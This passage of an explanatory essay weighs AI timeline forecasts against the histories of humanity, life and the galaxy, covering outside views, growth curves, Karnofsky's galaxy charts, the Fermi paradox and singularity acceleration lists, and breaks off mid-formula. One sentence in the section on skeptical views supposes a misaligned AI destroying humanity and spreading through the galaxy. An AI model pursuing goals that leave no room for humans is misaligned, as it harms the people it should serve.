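# Judging AI timelines against the whole of human history and the history of life

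## The timescales and terms the argument uses

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters disagree by centuries about when it will come. Some writers argue for judging such forecasts against the whole of human history, or the whole history of life, because the few decades that anyone remembers are a poor sample. They say that over those longer spans the present already looks unusual and change has been speeding up, so another large change soon would fit the record. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky (2021) makes the modest claim that expecting transformative AI within decades is less extraordinary than it sounds. He defines the term a little more loosely, as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Opponents answer that growth is steady or slowing,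 or that any claim to live at a special time starts out improbable.

If one forecaster expects transformative AI in 20 years and another expects it in 300, their forecasts differ by 280 years, or about ten generations, and by a factor of 15. The first expects most people now alive to see it, while the second expects none of them to. How large the gap looks depends on the period it is compared with: it is more than three times the age of the programmable computer, about 2% of the time since farming began, and less than a ten-millionth of the time since life began.

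All of these measures are correct, but the choice among them greatly affects the argument. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, Karnofsky draws a timeline of the galaxy on which a delay of 500 years is too small to see. He grants that 500 years is also five to ten times as long as people have been building computers. He uses a linear axis because his claim concerns a small number of years out of a very large number. A logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the distance from today, would put 20 years and 300 years well apart. Karnofsky mentions a version that counts distance from the year 2100, on which the present would look least odd, but concedes that it would build his conclusion into the chart.

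### The dates

| Beginning of | Date | Years from then to 2026 | Share of the time since life began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life | at least 3.5 billion years ago | 3.5 billion | all of it |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago | 300,000 | 1 part in 12,000 |
| Farming | about 12,000 years ago | 12,000 | 1 part in 290,000 |
| Industry | late 1700s | about 250 | 1 part in 14 million |
| Programmable computers | 1941 | 85 | 1 part in 41 million |
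| AI research | 1956 | 70 | 1 part in 50 million |

The oldest date, for the start of life, is the least certain. Westall (2025), in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution*, finds abundant signs of life in rocks from 3.5 billion years ago onward. The signs at 3.7 to 3.8 billion years are tenuous, because lifeless chemistry can produce shapes and carbon signatures like those microbes leave. Genetic evidence suggests an earlier date. Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, used a molecular clock, which estimates when lineages split from the differences between the genes of living species. They put the last common ancestor of everything now alive at about 4.2 billion years ago. That organism already had a genome about as large as a modern bacterium's, so life itself would be older still. Using 4.2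 billion years instead of 3.5 billion shrinks every share in the table by a sixth, which is too little to affect any of the arguments.

The start of the human period depends on what counts as human. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, date the earliest evidence of *Homo sapiens* to about 300,000 years ago. Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues (2026), in *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, cite genetic evidence that the ancestor *Homo sapiens* shared with Neanderthals lived about 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. Writers on the long view often start much earlier. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, refers to the last few million years, which is closer to the age of the first stone tools, which Longman and Shaw date to 3.3 million years ago. Even that longer period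 is only a thousandth of the history of life.

Farming has no single start date either. People domesticated plants and animals independently in at least eleven regions, according to *Let's go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food, and the earliest domestic cereals are 12,000 to 11,000 years old. So for roughly 96% of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed, everyone lived by foraging. Farming reached northern Europe only about 4,000 years ago, and industry began in Britain in the late 1700s.

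The possible dates for the first computer differ by only a few years. According to the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of Computer History*, the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished the Z3 in 1941, the British code-breaking machine Colossus started work in 1944, and the American ENIAC was shown to the public in 1946. According to Union College's *Computers*, the Z3 read its program from 35mm film, and operators set up the other two with cables and switches. The first program to run from a computer's own electronic memory ran in Manchester on 21 June 1948. AI research has a more definite start. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* describes a 1956 summer project as the birth of the field. Its organiser, John McCarthy, proposed to work from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

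### Outside views, inside views and priors

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar past cases turned out, rather than on the details of the present case. The past cases that count as similar are its reference class. An inside view is a forecast based on the details and causes of the present case, which for AI might include the growth of computing power, research funding and the abilities of current systems.

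The usual illustration is a textbook project that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a school course on judgment and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how much longer the draft would take, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated the present team slightly below average. Yet minutes earlier his own guess had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

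Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the method. He favors the outside view instead because the record of past projects already includes delays from events such as illness, divorce and trouble with officials. Each is hard to foresee in a given project, but something of the kind nearly always happens.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department whose title they reused for a paper in 1979, had turned the idea into a procedure. (They wrote of "internal" and "external" approaches; the present names came later.) The procedure keeps both views. A forecaster chooses a reference class, finds its average, makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, and then pulls that estimate back toward the average:

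forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and what happened. The forecast is the class average when ρ is 0, because the details of the case don't help predict the outcome, and it is the intuitive estimate when ρ is 1. For example, a publisher might expect a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, ρ is roughly 0.6, and the forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

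Transformative AI has no set of closely comparable past cases. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that long-term forecasting always lacks directly relevant data on outcomes, and they gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of an essentially unique problem. Where past cases do exist, a forecaster can usually choose among several reference classes. A broad class gives better statistics, but its cases may have little in common with the one being forecast. The cases in a narrow class are more similar, though none may be as extreme. Transformative AI might belong with new technologies, economic revolutions or earlier failed predictions of machine intelligence, and a good part of the dispute is over which class to use.

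The procedure is also cautious, since it hardly ever predicts an outcome beyond the range of past ones. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation because a fallible forecaster who tries to predict the rare exceptions will also predict many that never happen. This caution does not necessarily favour late dates for transformative AI, because the forecast depends on which historical record is used. In Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the inside view is that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries finish catching up. His outside view, based on some 12,000 years of economic history, cast doubt on that forecast.

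A prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering the specific evidence for it. Outside views often supply priors, and people tend to use the two terms interchangeably, but Kahneman and Tversky kept them apart. An outside view is based on information about similar cases, whenever that information arrives. Kahneman's team heard about the 40% failure rate after a year of work, so for them it was new evidence against an opinion they already held. A prior can also be formed without past cases. Someone might simply assume that every century has the same chance of being the decisive one.

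### Measuring growth

Much of the argument is about economic growth, partly because output is one of the few quantities that researchers have tried to estimate for the whole of human history. Gross world product, or GWP, is the value of everything the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, is roughly 70 divided by its annual percentage growth rate. Roodman notes that GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at about 3.7% a year. The earliest doublings perhaps took millennia, though estimates for the distant past are very uncertain. At 2.5% a year, the world economy would double in 28 years. Explosive growth, meaning more than 30% a year, would double it in under three years.

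Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. In superexponential growth the percentage rate rises with size and the doubling times shrink. Roodman writes the two as

dy/dt = s·y  and  dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

where y is the size of the economy, s is a constant and B, when it is above zero, measures how strongly size feeds back into growth. Below are two imaginary economies that both start at size 1 and both take a century over their first doubling. The superexponential one has B = 1, which halves the doubling time with every doubling.

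| Size | Year reached, exponential | Year reached, superexponential | Length of the latest superexponential doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 years |
| 4 | 200 | 150 | 50 years |
| 8 | 300 | 175 | 25 years |
| 16 | 400 | 187.5 | 12.5 years |

In year 100 the two economies are the same size, and someone who knew only their sizes at the start and in year 100 could not tell which was which. By year 187 the superexponential economy is more than four times as large as the other. Its remaining doublings take 6.25 years, then 3.125 and so on, and they all happen before year 200, when the equation gives an infinite economy. A smaller positive B only postpones this. Each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before, so the infinite series of doublings takes the first doubling time divided by 1 − 2^(−B), which is about 341 years when B = 0.5.

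A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbolic curve that fits the past must stop fitting at some point, and the open question is how fast growth gets before then. Superexponential growth need not be hyperbolic. Roodman describes an economic model in which growth speeds up forever without reaching infinity at a finite date. The same history can also be described without a smooth curve, by dividing it into growth modes. These are long periods, such as foraging, farming and industry, that each have their own typical doubling time, and most of the acceleration happens in the transitions between them.

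### Special era, special century, next few decades

It is easy to slide between three conclusions that the long view might support, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The mildest claim is that we live in a special era, meaning that the present few thousand years are unusual in history. The table of dates largely establishes this, since farming, industry and computing all fall within the last 1 part in 290,000 of the history of life. The Cold Takes series also argues that the present rate of growth cannot last another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms to sustain it.

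The claim that we live in a special century is stronger than the claim that we live in a special era. If the era lasts 5,000 years, it contains fifty centuries, and we still need a reason to single out ours rather than the sixteenth or the thirtieth. Karnofsky's reason is the growth rate, which is the fastest in history and hasn't lasted long. But a century could be special for its growth, or for a nuclear war, and still end without transformative AI.

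The conclusion that transformative AI will come within a few decades needs the most evidence, because it specifies a date. Suppose someone is sure that it will arrive within the next 5,000 years and thinks every year equally likely. That person's prior for the next 30 years is 0.6%. Raising it to 50% takes evidence that is about 166 times as likely if transformative AI arrives in those 30 years as if it arrives later. Treating every year alike is crude, and a record of accelerating change would be one reason to stop doing it, which is why the shape of the growth curve matters so much to both sides. In the Cold Takes series, Karnofsky's prediction that the next few decades could be the most eventful of all is conditional, and he bases the case for transformative AI this century on estimates of the computing power it would need and a survey of AI researchers, not on history alone.

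A forecaster who expects transformative AI in 20 years and one who expects it in 300 can therefore agree entirely about the era but disagree about this century, since the second expects it in the 2320s. Even if the first is right, that alone would not make this the most important century, because other revolutions as large could follow.

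## The view that a few centuries make little difference on the scale of life's history

The astronomer Martin Rees states this view briefly in *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future* (2015). He notes that cautious forecasters expect machines to overtake human abilities over centuries rather than decades. He sets the disagreement aside because either period is "but an instant" compared with the time natural selection took to produce humans, and less than a millionth of the time still to come. His point is about the far future, in which he expects machines to do nearly all the thinking. He thinks the change has already begun, but he does not use the long view to estimate when it will finish.

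Rees also called the present century special, for a different reason. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, he noted that Earth is 45 million centuries old and that this is the first century in which one species can decide the fate of the biosphere. In the same passage he warned that nobody can predict how technology will develop as far ahead as 2050.

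### This century, later or never

Karnofsky draws timelines of the galaxy to answer people who find his forecast too strange to take seriously, as he did himself for years. The timelines cover about 15 billion years, nearly all of it in the past, and end when settlers from Earth have filled the Milky Way. He gets the length of the future part, about 1.4 billion years, by dividing the distance to the galaxy's outer edge by the speed of a fast existing spacecraft. He expects the true figure to be far smaller.

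Karnofsky thinks AI could set off an explosion in productivity by 2100. Spacecraft could then carry robots to other planets, where they would mine materials, build computers and set up settlements powered by starlight. Whoever directed this expansion might be able to fix the settlements' values for billions of years. In 2021 he estimated about a 50% chance that AI able to automate scientific research would be developed by 2060, and a two-thirds chance by 2100. If that AI leads to expansion across the galaxy, people alive today are among the first of a vast number who will ever exist, and the beings who fill the galaxy will have originated around one star out of hundreds of billions. He calls this "wild" and concedes that readers may find it easier to believe he has delusions of grandeur.

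He then describes what he calls the "conservative" view, which expects the same outcome later. Today's AI may have fundamental limits, and the missing breakthroughs may take 500 years, about as long as has passed since the Scientific Revolution began. In a much slower version, economies stagnate, today's civilisations crumble, and many others rise and fall before one of them spreads through the galaxy 100,000 years from now. That is ten times as long as has passed since civilisation began in the Levant. Neither delay moves anything on his chart by a whole pixel, and he concludes that "in the scheme of things" the conservative view and his own are the same.

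The "skeptical" view is that humanity and its descendants will never spread through the galaxy. Karnofsky lists many ways this could happen. Settling other planets might be impossible, or possible but unpopular, or too hard to keep up for billions of years. Humanity might destroy itself, though if a misaligned AI (one with goals of its own that leave no room for humans) were the cause, the AI could spread through the galaxy instead. Aliens might get there first, though they haven't in over 13 billion years. He puts the combined chance of all these at more than 50%, but says he would feel "very weird" calling them overwhelmingly likely.

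So by Karnofsky's own estimate, the galaxy will probably stay unsettled. He finds it strange to be very confident that expansion won't happen, but a reader who gives it a 30% or 40% chance is close to his own position. In a 2021 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he argued that even people who are sure it will never happen must accept that they live in the tiny slice of history that contains most of its scientific and economic progress. He also found it odd to rule out a galactic civilisation so soon after people built the first computers and spaceships.

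### The size of a pixel

Suppose the chart is 1,000 pixels wide and covers 15 billion years. Each pixel covers 15 million years, so a delay of 500 years takes up about 0.00003 of a pixel. For the delay to fill one pixel, the chart would have to be 30 million pixels wide, or about eight kilometres on an ordinary monitor. The table gives the same calculation for charts covering shorter spans, and includes the 280-year gap between a forecast of 20 years and one of 300.

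| What the 1,000 pixels cover | Years per pixel | 280 years, in pixels | 500 years, in pixels | 100,000 years, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The galaxy, past and future (15 billion years) | 15 million | 0.00002 | 0.00003 | 0.007 |
| Life on Earth (3.5 billion years) | 3.5 million | 0.00008 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| *Homo sapiens* (300,000 years) | 300 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 333 |
| Civilisation (10,000 years) | 10 | 28 | 50 | 10,000 |
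| Programmable computers (85 years) | 0.085 | 3,300 | 5,900 | 1.2 million |

On the chart of our species, 500 years is a thin line. On the chart of civilisation it is a twentieth of the width, and on the chart of computing it runs off the edge and would need nearly six more screens to fit. The two conservative delays, 500 years and 100,000 years, look the same on the galaxy chart, but 100,000 years is a third of the time that *Homo sapiens* has existed and ten times the length of civilisation.

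On the galaxy chart, the whole history of *Homo sapiens* fits into a fiftieth of a pixel, so foraging, farming, industry and computing all lie on top of one another. The chart would look almost the same if the Romans had built transformative AI, or if nobody builds it for another ten million years, so it can't help anyone choose between 2046 and 2326.

A few centuries look negligible on a timeline of life's history partly because the axis is linear. Karnofsky argues that a logarithmic axis would look no less strange, since the milestones in the middle are so close together compared with the stretches before and after them. That is true if the axis counts years since the galaxy began, which would squeeze recent events even closer together. But on a logarithmic axis that counts years ahead from today, with 1,000 pixels covering one year to 10 billion, each tenfold increase in the wait takes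 up 100 pixels, and forecasts of 20 and 300 years are 118 pixels apart. This is closer to how people plan, since another 280 years would change nearly everything they would do about AI if they expected to wait 20 years, but nothing if they expected to wait ten million.

One reader of the essay proposed counting lives instead of years. About 7 billion of the 115 billion humans who had ever lived were alive at the time, and because people now live longer, they accounted for about 15% of all human experience so far. They would fill 150 of the 1,000 pixels on a chart of human experience. Karnofsky answered that he finds it wild how early we are compared with everyone who would ever live in a settled galaxy. But that comparison makes the present unusual only if the galaxy fills up, which he thinks is less likely than not.

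*Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* gives Karnofsky's reasons for choosing the longest span, which have little to do with dates. He describes trying to look at charts as an observer billions of years old would. He thinks that far more people will live in the coming billions of years than in the next few generations, so anything that affects the long run matters more. He also thinks the exercise helps correct the assumption that the last few generations are normal. These are good reasons to pay attention to the long run, and a galactic chart may be the right one for judging what is at stake. But while an observer that old who had never heard of computers could reasonably treat 2046 and 2326 as equivalent, we know about computers and so have less reason to. Similarly, an earthquake next year and one in 2300 fall at the same point on a chart of Earth's history, but a city writing its building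 rules needs to know which to expect.

### The empty galaxy

The essay's other support is that expansion through the galaxy looks feasible and the galaxy looks empty. Karnofsky would not find our situation wild if we lived in a crowded galaxy and knew we were latecomers, or if space travel and computers had never looked possible.

This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everyone was. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), even slow ships could cross the Milky Way in roughly 100 million years, about a hundredth of the galaxy's age. Any spacefaring species has therefore had plenty of time to reach Earth.

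Karnofsky favours the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, and for this he relies on Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. They start from the Drake equation, which estimates the number N of detectable civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying seven quantities:

N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In the Drake equation, R\* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the fraction of them with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets in each such system. The other terms are the fraction of those planets on which life starts (f_l), the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence (f_i), the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable (f_c), and the number of years for which they stay detectable (L). Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each term. The result is often a large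 number of detectable civilizations, which makes it seem baffling that we have detected none.

Sandberg and colleagues use a toy example to show how relying on single best guesses can mislead. Suppose nine unknown fractions, multiplied together, give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10^44. If we instead draw each fraction at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

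The real uncertainty is far wider, especially about how easily life starts. Sandberg and colleagues let the rate at which life starts vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, a central value they consider generous. The average number of civilisations in the galaxy is then 27 million, but the median is 0.32, and the chance that we are alone is 52%. When they set every other quantity to the most optimistic value in the literature, that chance was still 41%.

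The 52% does not take into account any observations of the sky. How much the lack of any sign of other civilisations raises it depends on what we could have expected to see. Hearing nothing from 1,000 nearby stars raises it only to 53%. The observation that nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy raises it to 99.6%, but only in a model where civilisations do settle other stars. Someone who doubts that settlement is possible has no reason to accept the 99.6%, so the empty galaxy does little to change the skeptical view. One reader asked how Karnofsky could call the galaxy empty when only two probes had left the solar system. A fair answer from these figures is that an empty galaxy is quite plausible, but close to certain only if we assume that civilisations settle other stars.

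Karnofsky infers that our species has already taken the hardest steps toward a galactic civilisation. Sandberg and colleagues' model partly supports him. Accounting for the lack of any sign of alien civilisations lowers the model's median estimate for how often life starts by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but lowers its estimate for how long civilisations last by a factor of two at most. The main obstacle is therefore probably in the past. But Sandberg and colleagues say this silence is only very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct or whether interstellar travel is possible. Their result removes one reason for pessimism without making expansion any more feasible.

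In a later model, the galaxy can be silent without life being so rare. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) simulates planets on which life arises, evolves, dies out or reaches a space age, with a limit on how far away anyone can detect it. Even with many habitable planets, the median chance of contact stayed below 42% across a wide range of assumptions. It fell below 6% when planets typically needed about 4.5 billion years to produce a spacefaring species, as Earth did. If that is right, we should expect silence even in a galaxy with other life, and the silence is weaker evidence that the hardest steps are behind us. Karnofsky's view could still hold, because he counts any galaxy as wild if its aliens leave humans free to expand. He also says that finding signs of intelligent life elsewhere would move him a long way from his view, because whatever had stopped those species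 from spreading would probably stop us too.

Which model is better has little bearing on the date of transformative AI. Life began on Earth billions of years ago, and knowing whether that was a common or a freak event would not help us choose between 2046 and 2326.

### From a strange era to a date

Karnofsky's argument works best against someone who accepts that humanity will settle the galaxy in 500 years and rejects his forecast only because it sounds too strange. That person already believes that we live at the very start of a galactic civilisation. Since they accept that large coincidence, they need a reason other than strangeness to reject his forecast for this century, which adds less to it.

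Several readers thought Karnofsky had understated the size of the step. One compared a forecast that self-replicating robots will leave Earth within thirty years and go on to enclose the galaxy's stars with a forecast that humanity will die out within a million years. This reader accepted that both may be odd but considered the first much odder. The same reader argued that human judgment is no more reliable just because every possible future is odd, and that people may be drawn to the idea of a decisive moment within their own lifetime but not to one 100,000 years away. Another reader defended Karnofsky, arguing that anyone suspicious of coincidences should begin with the claim that we are this early in the history of a settled galaxy, because doubting AI timelines does not remove that coincidence.

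Karnofsky conceded that the conservative view is significantly less wild than his and that a reasonable person could prefer it for that reason. He asked only that nobody impose "an inordinate burden of proof" on moving from that view to his. This claim is much weaker than saying the two views are the same, and it is easier to defend.

The galaxy chart still provides no evidence for the earlier date. Computers would be just as new, and the sky just as quiet, whether transformative AI were 20 years away or 300. Someone who thought the later date four times as likely before seeing the chart should still think so afterwards. Karnofsky reaches a similar result with a rough calculation. If humanity will launch a galactic civilisation at some point in the next 100,000 years, any given century has about one chance in 1,000 of being the one. He grants that this is still about 100 times too low to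 match his forecasts, and looks to economic growth and the short history of AI research for the rest of his support. Critics of the series have complained that he lists facts that make the present unusual without showing that they make transformative AI more likely. They are right about the galaxy chart, which makes our time just as remarkable for cars and skyscrapers as for AI.

A different difficulty is that a disaster could wipe out both humanity and the fragile power and communications networks that any AI would depend on. One reader raised this possibility and saw nothing wild in it. The reader started from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe from all causes and a 1 in 10 chance from AI. Subtracting the second from the first leaves about 1 in 15 per century from everything else. Karnofsky agreed that extinction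 before any expansion into space would not be particularly wild, and objected only to treating it as definite or overwhelmingly likely.

The estimate is a bigger problem for the conservative view than either of them noted. If the risk stayed at 1 in 15 per century, humanity would have about a 71% chance of lasting 500 years, a 0.1% chance of lasting 10,000, and practically no chance of lasting 100,000. A steady risk is a crude assumption, and the risk may well fall once people have settled other planets or learned to manage their own technology. But a forecast of expansion in 100,000 years depends on such a fall, while a forecast of 500 years does not, so the two predictions are very different even though they look the same on the scale of life's history. Other readers doubted that civilisations could keep rising and falling for that long. One argued that farming has existed only in the unusually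 stable climate of the last 12,000 years or so, and another noted that people have already used up the oil that lay near the surface. If they are right, a long delay makes it more likely that expansion never happens, but it doesn't make expansion this century any more likely.

In practice, a difference of a few centuries matters most to the people who live through them. Karnofsky accepts that the conservative view lacks "the same urgency for our generation", but adds that even a tiny influence on the world 100,000 years from now might be enormously important. That may be a reason to care about the distant future, but a government that expects transformative AI in the 2040s has to write rules for it now, whereas it could leave the job to people who will know far more if it expected the technology in the 2320s.

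Karnofsky has since joined the AI company Anthropic, where he works on its policy for handling the risks of more powerful models. He returned to the subject in August 2025 in Clearer Thinking's podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), whose listed topics include slowing innovation and the risk of collapse. According to a machine-made summary of the episode, he still thinks that people misjudge the future because they have seen only a tiny fraction of human history. In that summary, the case for a special time again depends mainly on the growth of the last 200 to 300 years. A delay of three centuries would be noticeable on that scale.

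## The view that major events have come faster since life began

The years 2046 and 2326 look the same on a chart of the galaxy's timeline, because all of human history is too short to show. To learn more from the same billions of years, several writers have measured the gaps between major events. They find that the gaps keep shrinking from the origin of life to the present, and some have calculated when the gaps would reach zero. Most of those dates fall in this century.

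Roodman credits François Meyer with perhaps the first version, a "law of evolutionary acceleration" from 1947. Meyer's evidence from human history was four dates that he took to mark upswings in development: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. If that pattern continued, the next upswing would have come around 2014, and the gaps would shrink to zero around 2194. Three gaps are very little evidence for a trend, and Meyer's explanation drew on Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in a way that Roodman calls pseudoscientific.

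### How the chart works

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous with several charts in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The singularity of the title is a transformation driven by machine intelligence, which he expected in 2045. Each chart plots a list of major events, with how many years ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and how many years passed before the next one on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. The dates below come from *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018), which reproduces a list that the forecaster Theodore Modis compiled and Kurzweil used.

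| Event | Years before 2000 | Years to the next event on the list | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.50 |
| First cells with nuclei | 2 billion | 1 billion | 0.50 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 0.75 |
| Farming | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 0.50 |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 0.58 |
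| Steam engine | 225 | 125 | 0.56 |
| Radio, cars, modern physics | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Transistor, DNA, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

The full list has 27 events and starts with the Milky Way. No gap on it is less than a third of the event's age or more than nine-tenths. If the gap were always the same share k of the age, then

log(gap) = log(k) + log(age)

and the points would lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Kurzweil takes the line to show that technology carries on smoothly from the biological evolution that produced it, and that both have been speeding up.

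Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called this extension "utterly invalid". A logarithmic axis that counts back from today cannot show the future, and he said the charts show only that change accelerated in the past. He based his own date on trends in computing power. That is a fair defence, but it means the charts do not support 2045 or any other date.

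Korotayev did get a date from them. He turned the chart upside down, plotting the number of major events per year instead of the gap between them, and let the end point vary until the curve fitted best. For Modis's list he found

events per year = 2.054 / (2029 − year)

which gives one major event per thousand years around 29 CE, one per century around 1829, and infinitely many in 2029. This is a hyperbolic curve, although Kurzweil calls the trend exponential. Korotayev then did the same with 20 turning points that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had chosen, running from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991, and got 2027. Panov himself had used a different method. According to Korotayev (2017), in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, he found that each phase was 2.67 times shorter than the one before and that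 the series ended in 2004. So two ways of fitting one list gave dates 23 years apart.

Nazaretyan makes the claim most strongly in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, saying that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a turning point for the whole planet around the middle of this century. Korotayev objects that the Australian never calculated a date, that Kurzweil never formally extended the curve, and that Panov's answer was 2004. Korotayev also doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. World population followed the same kind of curve until the early 1970s and then diverged from it, and he thinks the pace of major events has also begun to slow. He republished the analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025).

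### How a steady history can look like an accelerating one

The main objection is that the lists may reflect how people remember events rather than how often they happened. Recent events are better documented, and writers divide them more finely.

Suppose that ten notable events happen every year, forever, with no speeding up at all. Someone in 2000 makes a list and includes each event with a probability of 0.144 divided by its age in years. An event from ten years ago has about a 1.4% chance of getting in, and one from a thousand years ago has about a 0.014% chance. The number of listed events between ages a and b is then, on average,

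10 × 0.144 × ln(b/a)

which comes to one whenever b is twice a.

| Period | Events that happened | Events listed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 years ago | 100 | 1 |
| 100 to 200 years ago | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 years ago | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 million to 2 million years ago | 10 million | 1 |

A typical list made in 2000 might have events from 10, 20, 40 and 80 years earlier, and so on. Each gap is half the age of the earlier event, so the chart is a straight line with a slope of 1, even though nothing accelerated. The gaps shrink to nothing in 2000 because the list was made then. Someone who chose events the same way in the year 1000 would have drawn the same line, ending in 1000. Kevin Kelly makes this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, arguing that a chart drawn in 1800 would have put the singularity in 1800.

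The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised the same doubt about his own pattern in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*. In his pattern, the gap between breakthroughs in computing roughly halved each time: a mechanical calculator in 1623, Babbage's program-controlled machine in the 1830s, the theory and first working computers of the 1930s, and the web in 1990. The next was due by 2015, and the series would converge between 2030 and 2040. He wondered whether the pattern was a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. In *2006* (2007), he suggested a general rule that memories and history books give equal space to exponentially longer stretches of time as they go further back. He thought this might explain why there have always been plenty of prophets saying the end is near.

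For real lists from around 2000, Korotayev's end dates are nearly 30 years later, but those dates depend heavily on the last few entries. In his fit to Panov's list, the distance from an event to the end point is 1.886 times the gap that follows it. The last gap is the 41 years from the information revolution, which Panov dates to 1950, to the fall of the communist bloc in 1991. Multiplying 41 by 1.886 gives 77 years, which puts the end point in 2027. If Panov had closed his list with the Moon landing of 1969, the same calculation would give 1986. It is hard to see why the fall of the communist bloc belongs in a series with the Cambrian explosion, and even harder to justify using it to set the date of the singularity.

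*Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery* gives recent centuries more space than the one-over-age rule predicts. The book starts in 4 million BC, but Karnofsky finds in *This Can't Go On* that 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. Those years take up 85% of the pages but about 1/8,000 of the time. Under the rule, a book covering everything up to a year before its publication would give them about 40% of its pages. Either discovery really did speed up, or reference works neglect the distant past even more than the rule implies.

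Both are probably true. The book's first entries cover large subjects such as stone tools, fire, religion and art, while its last pages include much smaller ones such as Halley's comet and warm superconductivity. Karnofsky admits that such books may favour the recent past, but he still believes that the last 500 years brought more advances than the previous several million, partly because economic growth shows a similar pattern. That seems right for science, which few people did full-time before 1500, but a page count can't measure how much faster science has advanced since then.

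### Modis's S-curve and its forecasts

Modis has done the most work on these lists, and he thinks the acceleration is ending. His first list came from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics suspected bias. For *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) therefore gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists. The lists included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and one that the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer drew up for him. Modis added the thirteenth list himself, partly because the other authors had neglected the twentieth century.

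He sorted the dates into time bins, making the older bins longer and sizing each so that it held a single cluster of events. He counted each cluster as a milestone, which gave him 28, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The clusters may be real, but bins that lengthen with age tend to produce milestones whose spacing also lengthens with age, which probably helps explain why the gaps in his list are so regular. If dates fell at random under the one-over-age rule in the example above, over 40% of gaps would be less than a third of the event's age, but none of the gaps in his list are that short.

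Modis wanted to measure complexity, roughly how hard the world is to describe. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumed that all 28 were about equally important, so that the complexity each one adds is proportional to 1 divided by the gap after it. He fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the slope of an S-shaped logistic curve

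total complexity = M / (1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

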